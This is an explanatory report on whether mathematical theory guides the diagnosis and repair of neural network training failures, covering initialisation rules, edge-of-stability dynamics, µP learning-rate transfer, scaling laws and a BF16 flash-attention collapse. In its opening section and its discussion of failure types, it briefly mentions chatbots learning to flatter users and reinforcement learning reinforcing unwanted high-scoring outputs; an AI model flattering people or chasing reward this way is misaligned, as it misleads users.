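# Whether mathematical theory can guide the diagnosis and repair of neural network failures

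## What does it mean to diagnose or repair a neural network with mathematics?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A computer, not a programmer, sets them by making many small corrections as it works through example data. These networks run chatbots, recognise images and translate text, but they also fail. A training run can collapse halfway through, a chatbot can learn to flatter its users during training, and a usually accurate image classifier can mislabel an easy photograph.

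Engineers have mostly dealt with such failures by trial and error. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that theory plays little role in daily practice, but they expect a quantitative theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, to replace much of the guesswork. Sceptics doubt that such a theory is possible, or that it would be worth the effort while experiments keep producing fixes.

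In this report, a diagnosis is a claim about the cause of a failure that an experiment could refute. "The corrections were too large" is a diagnosis because we can test it by retraining with smaller corrections, whereas "the model got confused" is too vague to test. A repair is a change to the training, the data or the weights that removes a failure without causing worse ones.

### How a network computes and learns

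*DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) defines a network as a chain of affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a constant vector) with nonlinear functions in between. One popular nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without nonlinear functions, the chain would reduce to a single affine map, so extra layers would add nothing.

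A small example network sorts inputs into two classes, A and B, and its constant vectors are all zero. The first weight matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, −1). Multiplying it by the input (1, 2) gives (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). This vector is the hidden embedding of the input. A second matrix, with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), converts the embedding into one raw score per class. These scores, called logits, are 1 for A and 0 for B. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Since e¹ is about 2.72 and e⁰ is 1, class A gets a probability of about 0.73 and class B about 0.27.

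Suppose the right answer is B. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is, and a common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Here the loss is 1.31, and it would be 0 if the network gave B a probability of 1. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. For the two weights that connect the first hidden value to the logits, the gradient is +0.73 for the weight leading to A and −0.73 for the weight leading to B, so the loss will fall if the first weight decreases and the second increases. Training moves every weight against its gradient, and the learning rate sets the size of the move. With a learning rate of 0.5, and the first matrix held fixed for simplicity, the weight for A drops from 1 to 0.63 and the weight for B rises from 0 to 0.37. The probability of B is now 0.43 and the loss is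 0.84. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times over a whole dataset.

A language model works the same way. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces a logit for every token that could come next. Llama 3 70B, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). Developers first train such a model on large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and the loss from this stage has become a standard measure of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text.

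### Stretching and curvature

Linear algebra can measure how far a matrix stretches a vector. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends (1, 1), whose length is 1.41, to (3, 9), whose length is 9.49, so it stretches that vector by a factor of 6.7. It sends (1, −1) to (3, −1), a stretch of only 2.2. The stretch in every other direction is between these two extremes, which are called the singular values of the matrix. The larger one is its spectral norm. The matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. The largest entry in the matrix is 5, so using that entry to estimate the maximum stretch would give too low a number.

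This matters in deep networks because the effect multiplies across layers. Ten matrices that each stretch a vector by a factor of 1.5 make it about 58 times as long, while ten that each halve it leave less than a thousandth of its length. Gradients pass backwards through the same matrices, so the same multiplication determines whether the early layers receive a huge correction, a sensible one or almost none.

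Optimisation theory also uses the curvature of the loss. The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian is a table that records how that slope changes as the weights move, with one row and one column per weight. For the two weights in the worked example, before the correction, the table has rows (0.20, −0.20) and (−0.20, 0.20). The curvature is 0.39 when the two weights move in opposite directions, as they did in training, and 0 when both rise by the same amount, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. These two values are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, limits how high the learning rate can be in plain gradient descent. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so researchers usually estimate a few of its eigenvalues instead of computing the whole table.

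### Attention

Most language models today are based on the transformer, an architecture that interleaves layers like those above with attention layers. Attention lets the vector for one token draw on the vectors for others. Serret compares it to looking something up in a database. Three trained matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) interprets the query as the information sought at the current position, the key as a label, and the value as the content. The layer scores each key by its dot product with the query and divides the score by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

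The division by √d is a small example of what we can calculate without training a network. Serret explains that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With 100 entries, scores of around 10 or −10 are therefore typical. A gap of 10 between two scores makes one token's weight about 22,000 times the other's, so nearly everything else drops out of the average. Dividing by √100 cuts the gap to 1 and the ratio to 2.7. The independence assumption is reasonable for a network with random starting weights, but much less so after training has shaped queries and keys to match each other.

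### Three kinds of failure

Developers report many kinds of faults. Humbatova and colleagues (2019) catalogued them in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), the catalogue contains 92 types of fault, drawn from 1,059 forum posts and code-repository issues and from interviews with 20 developers. Broader categories are enough to show where mathematics might help.

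Sometimes training breaks down, and the loss shoots upward, swings back and forth or stops moving. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) lists five such problems that a tool named AutoTrainer checks training logs for: vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, "dying ReLU", an oscillating loss and slow convergence. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from repeated shrinking or stretching across layers. The worked example contains a hint of dying ReLU, since its second hidden value was zero and so the weights leading out of it had a gradient of zero. A unit that outputs zero for every example in the dataset gets no corrections. Breakdowns are easy to notice because they show in the loss curve.

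In other cases the network scores well in training but learns the wrong behaviour. Humbatova and colleagues point out that a network can misbehave even when its code has no bugs, for instance because the training set was unbalanced. If 95 of every 100 chest scans are healthy, a network that always outputs "healthy" is right 95% of the time but useless to a doctor. Language models can also fail this way after pretraining, when developers apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a high score, even if they are not what the developers wanted. Pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage, as Kaplan notes, so a good pretraining curve does not show that the later stage went well.

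Finally, a finished model that mostly behaves as intended can still make mistakes on some inputs, such as misreading one image or giving a false date of birth. There may be no loss curve to consult, and retraining may cost too much. This kind of failure overlaps with the previous one, since the lung classifier also makes mistakes on some inputs, namely all the sick patients. The distinction still matters for repair, because correcting single answers leaves the cause in place when the training itself favoured the error.

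### What counts as theory

At least three different things are called theory in this field, and they deserve different amounts of trust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the mathematics of deep learning, marks the status of its statements so that readers can tell a theorem from a proof sketch or an empirical law.

A proof holds in every case that its assumptions cover. For example, ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so if ten layers each have a spectral norm of at most 1.5, no change to the input can grow by more than a factor of 58 as it passes through them. This bound describes the worst case, and a typical change may hardly grow at all. A proof's assumptions can also exclude the behavior we want to explain. Zhao gives the example of theorems about very wide networks whose internal features hardly change, which may explain why training converges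 but not how networks learn features.

An approximate calculation from first principles simplifies the equations of a network and its training to derive a number that researchers can check by experiment. The √d rule is one example. The simplified network may be infinitely wide or have no nonlinear functions, and the result is not guaranteed to hold for the real network. Simon and colleagues put most of their hopes in this kind of calculation, and prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on worst-case behaviour.

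Some regularities are found by measurement before anyone can explain them. Researchers plot one quantity against another, find a simple curve and look for the reason afterwards, much as Kepler's laws of planetary motion preceded their explanation. The best-known examples are scaling laws, in which loss falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. According to Simon and colleagues, no existing framework can reliably predict the exponents in advance for realistic networks. A trend without a known cause can also change without warning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A trend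 over calendar time is a looser regularity than a scaling law, but extending the earlier line would have given badly wrong predictions, and the line alone could not explain why.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the features and computations inside a trained network, whereas the theory above mostly concerns how training produces the network. Simon and colleagues call interpretability the biology of deep learning and their own programme its physics, and they describe interpretability as still largely qualitative. Interpretability might locate the internal parts that produce a wrong answer without explaining why training produced them.

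Empirical methods do not require a derivation. An engineer changes the learning rate, removes a component to see what breaks (an ablation), or compares two versions on a benchmark. Tools can automate some of this. One tool covered in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* recommends changes such as a different optimiser, batch size or number of layers. Trial and error can produce a good diagnosis. If lowering the learning rate fixes a training run and raising it again brings the fault back, the cause is fairly clear, even to someone who could not have calculated the safe value.

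### Judging whether the mathematics helped

Almost any fix can be given a mathematical explanation, so deciding whether to credit the mathematics requires asking whether the analysis identified the cause before the fix existed, whether it made a prediction that could have failed, and whether the fix followed from it.

A case counts as "theory-led" if the answer to all three questions is yes. It counts as "explained later" if engineers had the fix before a sound analysis of it was available. The analysis "misled" if it pointed towards a change that did not help or away from one that did.

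Philosophers of science have disputed since the nineteenth century whether a result supports a theory more when the theory predicted it in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reviews the debate. Karl Popper held that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions, because a flexible enough theory can be made to fit any result afterward. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher also supports giving weight to timing. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads on the next. Another calls all 99 correctly in advance and also predicts heads. Most people would trust the second person more, presumably because such a run of success suggests a reliable method. John Maynard Keynes thought that the date of a hypothesis adds nothing in itself. He argued that early hypotheses tend to have independent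 grounds behind them, and that these grounds provide the extra support.

Keynes may well be right about truth, because an explanation found after a repair can still be correct. It can also gain support from a new prediction that could have failed, which is why the test has separate questions for prediction and timing. But an analysis produced after the repair cannot have guided anyone to it, even if the analysis is true.

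Batch normalisation shows why diagnosis and repair are separate questions. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015. It adds layers that rescale a network's internal values to have mean 0 and variance 1 across each batch of examples. Networks trained faster and more stably with it. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that each layer normally has to keep adjusting to inputs whose distribution shifts as the earlier layers learn, and that the rescaling reduces this "internal covariate shift".

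In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalisation helps by stabilising a network's internal distributions. They trained an image classifier with batch normalisation and added random noise after the rescaling, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. This made the internal distributions less stable than in a network without normalisation. If stability caused the benefit, the benefit should have disappeared, but it hardly changed. The same noise stopped the network without normalisation from training at all.

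They argue instead that batch normalisation smooths the loss surface, so that the gradient at one point remains a good guide after a larger step. They measured this effect and proved a version of it under stated conditions. They also tried other ways of normalising, which shifted the distributions more than no normalisation did but still smoothed the surface and trained about as well as batch normalisation. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) likewise concludes that the original motivation does not seem to be a valid explanation.

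Batch normalization counts as a fix that was explained later. The covariate-shift account came first and led to the fix, but the cause it proposed failed an experimental test. The explanation that held up came three years after engineers had started using the layers.

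## Can the settings and results of a training run be calculated in advance?

Before a training run starts, engineers choose settings called hyperparameters, including the size of the random starting weights, the learning rate, the number of examples per step, and the width and depth of the network. They can try dozens of combinations on a small network and keep the best, but they may be able to afford only one full run of a very large model, so a formula that replaces the search would save a great deal of money. They would also like to know the final loss before paying for the run.

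### Starting weights

Calculation has worked well for setting the starting weights. Without it, the signal grows or shrinks enormously in deep networks, because each layer multiplies its size. A factor of 1.5 per layer makes the signal about 640 million times as large after fifty layers, and a factor of 0.7 shrinks it to about a fifty-millionth of its original size. Training can hardly begin in either case.

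Each unit in a layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a random weight and adds the results. If the weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ², the variance of the sum is nσ² times the average squared input. The signal keeps its size when nσ² = 1, so a typical weight has size 1/√n. For a layer with 256 inputs, that is 1/16. Simon and colleagues trace this rule to 1998 work by LeCun and colleagues and note that it follows easily from the central limit theorem.

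Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio applied the same reasoning in 2010 to the gradients that travel backwards. The gradient that reaches an input is a sum over the layer's m outputs, so it keeps its size when mσ² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if n and m are equal, so Glorot and Bengio compromised on a variance of 2/(n + m). In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues adapted the calculation to ReLU, which sets about half of the values to zero and so halves the average square. To compensate, the variance has to double from 1/n to 2/n. Without this correction, each layer multiplies the signal by about 0.71, leaving about a thirty-millionth of it after fifty layers. He and colleagues found that a deep ReLU network that stalled under the older rule trained successfully under theirs.

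Theory led the work in this case, since the calculation identified a cause, predicted how fast the signal would fade with depth, and gave the formula for the repair. But the calculation is guaranteed to hold only at the start of training, because the weights stop being independent once training adjusts them to the data and to each other.

### The stability limit

The learning rate is harder to calculate in advance because the right value depends on the curvature of the loss. The simplest curved loss is ½λx², where x is a single weight and λ is the curvature. Its gradient is λx, so a step with learning rate η moves the weight from x to (1 − ηλ)x. With λ = 4 and η = 0.4, the factor is −0.6, so the weight jumps across the minimum at every step but lands closer to it each time. With η = 0.6, the factor is −1.4, and a weight that starts at 1 moves to −1.4, 1.96, −2.74 and so on. The weight diverges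 when η exceeds 2/λ. In a network with many weights, the direction with the largest curvature becomes unstable first, so the limit on η is 2 divided by that curvature, which is called the sharpness.

Measuring the sharpness once is not enough to keep training below this limit, because the sharpness changes during training. Cohen and colleagues tracked it in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), using full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole dataset. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. The loss began to fluctuate from step to step but kept falling over longer stretches.

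They also described which learning rates lead to this state. Suppose that with infinitely small steps the sharpness would start at 10 and peak at 400. A learning rate below 2/400, or 0.005, keeps training on the same smooth path throughout. A rate between 0.005 and 2/10, or 0.2, follows that path only until the sharpness reaches 2/η. To keep training stable throughout, an engineer would have to use a rate forty times lower than the highest one that is stable at the start.

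In a real network the curvature depends on the weights, so training does not diverge beyond the limit, even though the formula for ½λx² implies that it should. Simon and colleagues credit Damian and colleagues (2022) with a general account of this, based on the third derivatives of the loss, which measure how the curvature changes as the weights move.

The mechanism can be seen in the toy loss ½cx², in which the sharpness c is itself a trainable weight. The gradient for c is ½x², so each step lowers c, and lowers it more when x is large. With η = 0.1, the limit on c is 20. If c starts at 21 and x at 0.1, x at first grows in size by 10% a step while c hardly moves. When x gets close to 1.5, each step lowers c by about 0.1. By then c has fallen to 20, and the oscillation dies away. In a real network the sharpness then tends to rise again, and the cycle repeats. Theorists have proved that this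 rise in sharpness occurs in deep networks without nonlinear functions, but according to Simon and colleagues they still lack a quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

Predicting each jump is difficult. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen and colleagues instead derived an equation for the path averaged over the oscillations, which they call the central flow. The loss along this path falls steadily, and the loss engineers see is that loss plus a contribution from the oscillations. A jagged loss curve can therefore hide steady progress, which matters when deciding whether to stop a run.

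*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the central flow as an excellent approximation to gradient descent in experiments across many datasets and architectures, but calls its original derivation heuristic. The paper gives a more careful derivation by splitting the loss into a dominant part and a part that is weaker by a factor ε. The central flow is then the formal limit of gradient descent as ε goes to zero.

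*Edge Flow* (2026) compares the central flow more closely with real training on a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. The central flow matched the course of training on the measures tested, including the loss, but it holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η. In the real run, the sharpness overshot that value and swung around it before settling, and it settled somewhat above 2/η once several directions had become unstable. A rival model with a separate equation for the size of the oscillations reproduced the overshoot, though its swings did not quite match the real ones. These results are for full-batch training, and the equations leave out the noise added by the small random batches used to train language models.

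Engineers were already training networks at the edge of stability when Cohen and colleagues measured the effect, and the explanation of why training still succeeds there came later. The classical limit did identify the value at which the sharpness settles, but using it to choose the learning rate would have excluded rates at which networks train successfully.

### Moving a learning rate from a small model to a large one

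A stability limit does not determine the best learning rate, so engineers search for it. They would like to search on a small model to save compute. With standard settings, however, the best rate changes with the network's width (the number of values in each hidden layer), so the best rate for a small model is not the best for a wider one.

The maximal update parameterisation, or µP, is a set of rules for scaling a network's starting weights and learning rates so that the best learning rate changes little as the network gets wider. Yang and Hu derived it in 2021. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), they originally aimed to study how infinitely wide networks learn features.

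A hidden unit with n inputs, each of size about 1, starts with random weights of mixed signs. Their contributions mostly cancel, so weights of size 1/√n produce an output of about 1. The weight changes in a training update instead all push the output in the same direction, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input. If every weight changes by η, the output changes by about nη.

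Adam, an optimiser commonly used for language models, rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a width of 256, one step therefore changes the output by about 0.26. With a width of 4,096, the change is about 4.1, far more than the original output. To keep the change constant, the hidden-layer learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/width, here by a factor of 16. Someone who assumed that updates cancel as random weights do would have divided it by only 4. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) describes the method as a heuristic based on a single step at the start of training, and extends it to networks with parallel branches by fixing the average size of the change across layers.

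Other layers need different rules. The embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, has in effect one input because each token selects a single row of its matrix, so its learning rate should not fall with width. The final layer starts with weights of about 1/n instead of 1/√n. Simon and colleagues explain that under the older 1/√n scaling, the internal features of very wide networks hardly change. Smaller final weights make the earlier layers change more, so the network learns features.

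Yang, Hu and colleagues tested the method in practice in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a model with 40 million parameters (adjustable values) and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as the pretraining.

Later work mostly confirms that the learning rate transfers across width, but adds conditions. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls µP a notable achievement of modern theory. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) tested it on models in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The best learning rate rose slightly with width but was stable enough to reuse. The learning rate also transferred under a simpler scheme that left the router unscaled and had no theoretical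 guarantee.

Scaling up a run can change its length as well as the model's width. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best peak learning rate falls as training gets longer. It proposes dividing the rate by the cube root of the factor by which training is lengthened, so a run eight times as long would use half the rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that µP transfer works mainly in the early stages of training. Making it last longer requires adjusting the weight decay, a setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

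Learning rate transfer can also fail. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) applied µP to networks that stand in for slow calculations in particle physics, and found a clear instability when it transferred the learning rate to the largest networks.

Some developers fit a rule to measurements instead. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The K2 team tested many learning rates on small models and found that the best rate fell roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of parameters used for each token. They used this rule to set the rates for all six models, from 0.0008 for the smallest to 0.00014 for the largest. The rule is close to the 1/width scaling that µP prescribes for hidden layers, because the number of weights at a fixed depth grows with the square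 of the width. The agreement is good evidence for the µP calculation, but it also supports critics who argue that careful measurement could have found the rule without theory.

The infinite-width argument only partly explains why µP works. It shows that training approaches a definite limit as width grows, so the best learning rate should eventually settle. But transfer from a small model requires the best rate at width 256 to be near its final value already, which the argument does not show. The usual analysis also keeps the number of steps fixed as width goes to infinity, but the 32-billion-parameter K2 model has a width of 5,120 and trained for 1.1 million steps.

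Proofs have only begun to close this gap. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou (2026) with the first formal proof of learning rate transfer across width, which covers networks without nonlinear functions. It also cites Noci and colleagues (2024), who found that sharpness under µP stays very consistent across widths. This may partly explain the transfer, since the stability limit would then also change little with width.

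*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer* reports that µP transfers well even though its assumptions do not hold, and that one change to the standard scheme made it transfer essentially as well as µP. As the paper's title suggests, the important factor is the embedding layer's learning rate. The calculation for single-input layers offers a plausible reason. If the whole network shares one learning rate, a rate low enough for a wide hidden layer is too low for the embedding layer. Most of µP's benefit might then come from how it sets the embedding layer's rate.

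Theory still guided the development of µP. The derivation came before the tuning method, implied that the best learning rate would stay the same as width changed, and supplied the scaling factors. Doubts about the infinite-width argument concern why the prediction succeeds, and perhaps how much of µP is necessary.

Changing the batch size, the number of examples per step, also requires a new learning rate. For plain stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the course of training nearly unchanged. This makes sense if the gradient barely changes between neighbouring steps, since one double step then has nearly the same effect as two single ones. Theorists derived the rule only later, by treating training as a continuous random process. For Adam-like optimisers, Simon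 and colleagues cite an argument that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size.

Neither rule determines which batch size to choose. The K2 team started from a batch size close to that of DeepSeek-V3, another lab's model, and tested scaled-down versions on small networks. Halving the batch cut the final training loss by between 2.7% and 5.1%. The gains on held-out text were about 1% or less, and at one of three network widths the result was slightly worse. Based on these trials, the team halved the batch size for the largest model.

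### Scaling laws

Researchers use scaling laws to estimate how good a finished model will be. The simplest form is L = aC^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. Text is never completely predictable, so many versions add a constant for the loss that no model can remove.

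OpenAI's *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020) found power laws of this kind for model size, amount of data and computation. Some held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as width and depth had little effect within a wide range. A developer can use the fitted curves to decide how to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more data. The K2 team used similar forecasts to pick its mixture of training data. It predicted benchmark scores at full scale instead of comparing scores from small runs, and chose a mixture dominated by web text.

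Several theories try to explain the exponents. One starts from the dimension of the data. If examples lie on a d-dimensional surface and a network in effect divides it into N patches, the width of each patch shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the error falls as a fixed power of that width, the loss follows a power law in N, with a smaller exponent when d is larger. Other theories start from power laws already present in the tasks, or from the way networks pack many features into few dimensions. Simon and colleagues add that the exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser. They see recent progress, but developers still have to measure the exponents for realistic networks.

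Scaling laws are therefore measured regularities that are useful for planning, but none of the three verdicts applies to them yet. They would count as explained if someone derived the exponents and the derivation passed new tests.

### Forecasting the loss

The K2-Horizon models are a recent example of regularity within a training run. Four of them, with 3.7, 7, 32 and 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model that uses fewer than 5 billion parameters per token. When the K2 team divided each model's loss by its median over the last 1% of steps and plotted the result against progress through the run, the four curves nearly coincided.

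The division forces the curves to meet at the end, as the team points out, but not to agree earlier. The team had scaled the learning rate and weight decay together with model size and the amount of data, and it cites Bergsma and colleagues (2026), who found that loss curves coincide under such scaling. A developer could use a small model's curve to check whether a larger run is on course, but could not use it to predict the final loss, which the division removes, or the sudden loss spikes that interrupted some of the K2 runs. The match is also a regularity found by experiment.

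Forecasts by calendar date are less reliable. Cotra and colleagues found that the decline in the loss of OpenAI's models sped up sevenfold, using data that Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Under a simple power law, with computation growing by the same factor every year, the decline should have slowed, because the reducible loss would shrink by the same percentage each year and therefore by a smaller amount.

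The break does not refute the power law, because dates don't show how much computation went into each model. For the power law to produce a sevenfold faster fall, the yearly growth factor of computation has to be raised to the seventh power. If computation had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow about 2,200-fold a year. If it had been growing by only 20% a year, it would have to grow about 3.6-fold a year.

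In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for something like the slower case. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and quickly applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity. gw does not claim to know this but treats it as the default explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same graph with training computation on the horizontal axis. That graph would help to explain the improvement. If the models lay close to a single power law, the change would be in how much computation OpenAI used. If the newer models fell below it, better methods or data would be the likelier cause.

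Part of the break could also come from the measurement. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which Raschka explains is the usual loss averaged over all tokens, so it depends on how the software cuts text into tokens. If a passage has a total loss of 100 and consists of 100 tokens, the average is 1. If a new tokeniser cuts it into 80 tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to 1.25 although the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also notes that the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts that it is. The tokeniser change came well before 2026, so it could have distorted the earlier slope but would not by itself produce a sharp fall two years later.

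The simple power law was misleading as a forecast by date because, with steady growth in computation, it predicted a slowdown when an acceleration was coming. Whether the law is useful for predicting loss from computation is a separate question that OpenAI's graph cannot test.

Even a correct forecast of the loss would leave much about the model unknown. Kaplan writes that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Raschka finds that it tracks perceived performance surprisingly well. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, observes that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

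## Can mathematics trace a failed training run to its cause?

A run with well-chosen settings can still collapse after weeks of normal progress. Sometimes the steps exceed the stability limit set by the curvature of the loss. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic caused the three failures below, even though the training formulas were sound.

Most large models train partly in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers grows with their size. It is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, about 0.03 between 4 and 8, and 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. The computer rounds each result to the nearest available number. Over many calculations, the errors from rounding up and down usually cancel, so the format does little harm unless something biases the rounding in one direction.

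### The flash attention failure

Standard attention stores a score for every pair of tokens, or about a million scores for a text of 1,024 tokens. A layer repeats this in several parallel units called heads. Flash attention works through the text in blocks and never stores the full table of scores, which saves memory and time. In exact arithmetic, it gives the same result.

Users who trained GPT-2, a small language model, with flash attention in BF16 found that the loss exploded after several thousand steps. Switching back to standard attention or to FP32, a 32-bit format, prevented this but made training slower. The cause remained unknown for over two years, until Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, identified it. They recorded the order of the data in a failed run and reused it in every later run, so that two runs differed only in the change being tested.

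They first switched off the division into blocks. The run still failed, so the division was not the cause. They then examined the spectral norms of the weights and found that the norm of the attention weights rose sharply in the second of the model's 12 layers. Training failed when only that layer used flash attention, and was stable when that layer used standard attention and all the others used flash attention.

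The next step depended on the formula for the gradient of an attention score. For one query, let pⱼ be the attention weight on token j and vⱼ the value vector of that token, so that the output is O = Σ pⱼvⱼ. Let u be the gradient of the loss with respect to O. The dot product aⱼ = u·vⱼ measures how the loss would change if pⱼ alone increased. But the weights must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and the gradient for score j is pⱼ(aⱼ − δ), where δ = Σ pⱼaⱼ is the weighted average of the aⱼ.

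There are two ways to compute δ. The first is to add up pⱼaⱼ over all tokens, as in the definition. The second is to take the dot product of u and O, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic because O is the weighted average of the values. Flash attention uses the second way, since it needs only the saved output. When Qiu and Yao switched to the first, training became stable, so the failure had to come from rounding, most likely in O.

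Further tests confirmed this. Computing O in FP32, with everything else in BF16, was enough to prevent the collapse. Using FP32 for O in only six of the layer's 12 heads, the ones whose query weights had unusually large spectral norms, also prevented it. The only step in calculating O that needed FP32 was multiplying the values by the attention weights, which happens before softmax scales the weights to add up to 1.

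### Why the errors did not cancel

An error in δ has a simple effect on the weights. Suppose δ is too large by e. Each score gradient is then too small by pⱼe. The gradient for the query is the sum of the score gradients multiplied by the keys kⱼ and by the scale factor α (the 1/√d of attention), so it is off by −αe Σ pⱼkⱼ. The sum in this expression is the average key, weighted by attention, and we can write it as k̄. The query itself comes from multiplying the token's input vector x by a weight matrix. The error in that matrix's gradient, added up over all tokens T, is therefore

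error = −α Σ e_T k̄_T x_Tᵀ.

Each k̄_T x_Tᵀ is a table of every entry of k̄_T multiplied by every entry of x_T. It is called a rank-one matrix because all its rows are multiples of x_Tᵀ.

This sum would stay small if the errors e_T were positive about as often as negative, or if the matrices differed enough from one another. In the failing run, the matrices looked alike across tokens and training steps, and the errors in δ added up to a positive total over the hundred steps before the failure. Ten thousand errors of size 1 add up to only about 100 if their signs are random, but to 10,000 if they all have the same sign. The updates kept pushing the weights in one direction, so the spectral norm grew.

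The bias came from tokens tying for the largest score in a row. Before taking exponentials, softmax subtracts the row's largest score from every score in it, so the largest exponential is e⁰ = 1. When two tokens tie, both get a weight of exactly 1, and the computer adds their values without shrinking them. These values were mostly negative in the dimensions that caused trouble.

BF16 numbers between −2 and −4 are multiples of 0.015625, but the sum of two of them lies between −4 and −8, where BF16 has only multiples of 0.03125. About half of the possible sums therefore fall exactly midway between two BF16 numbers. Tokens with small attention weights add a small negative amount, which pushes the total past the midpoint, so it rounds away from zero. In Qiu and Yao's example, the total is −4.70399, just beyond the midpoint of −4.703125, and the computer stores it as −4.71875, an error of −0.0148.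 When the sum of the two large numbers is a BF16 number, rounding removes only the small added amount, which in this example would give an error of +0.0009. The large errors are all negative, so the output drifts downwards. The gradient u was also negative in the same dimensions, so multiplying it by these errors gave positive products, which made δ too large.

### A repair that worked on GPT-2

Qiu and Yao used this explanation to design a small change to softmax. Subtracting the same constant from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they chose a constant that avoids weights of exactly 1. When a row has a tied maximum above zero, their version subtracts two to eight times that maximum. When the tied maximum is below zero, it subtracts nothing. For the scores 3, 3 and 1, ordinary softmax subtracts 3, giving exponentials of 1, 1 and 0.135. Subtracting 6 instead gives 0.050,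 0.050 and 0.007. The probabilities are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06 either way, but the second set of exponentials fills the lower binary digits of the products, and the rounding is no longer biased.

With this change, the small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without collapsing, under two optimisers. A medium-sized version was stable for 100,000 steps. Qiu and Yao acknowledge that they analysed one failure in one kind of model. They say that larger models and formats such as 8-bit FP8 need separate study, and that their change may not help with other rounding errors.

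Theory guided the diagnosis and repair of the GPT-2 failure. Most of the search for the cause relied on ablation, but the most informative ablation, swapping between two mathematically equal formulas for δ, came from the algebra, and the repair followed from the explanation of the bias. The older workarounds, standard attention and FP32, were explained only after they were already in use.

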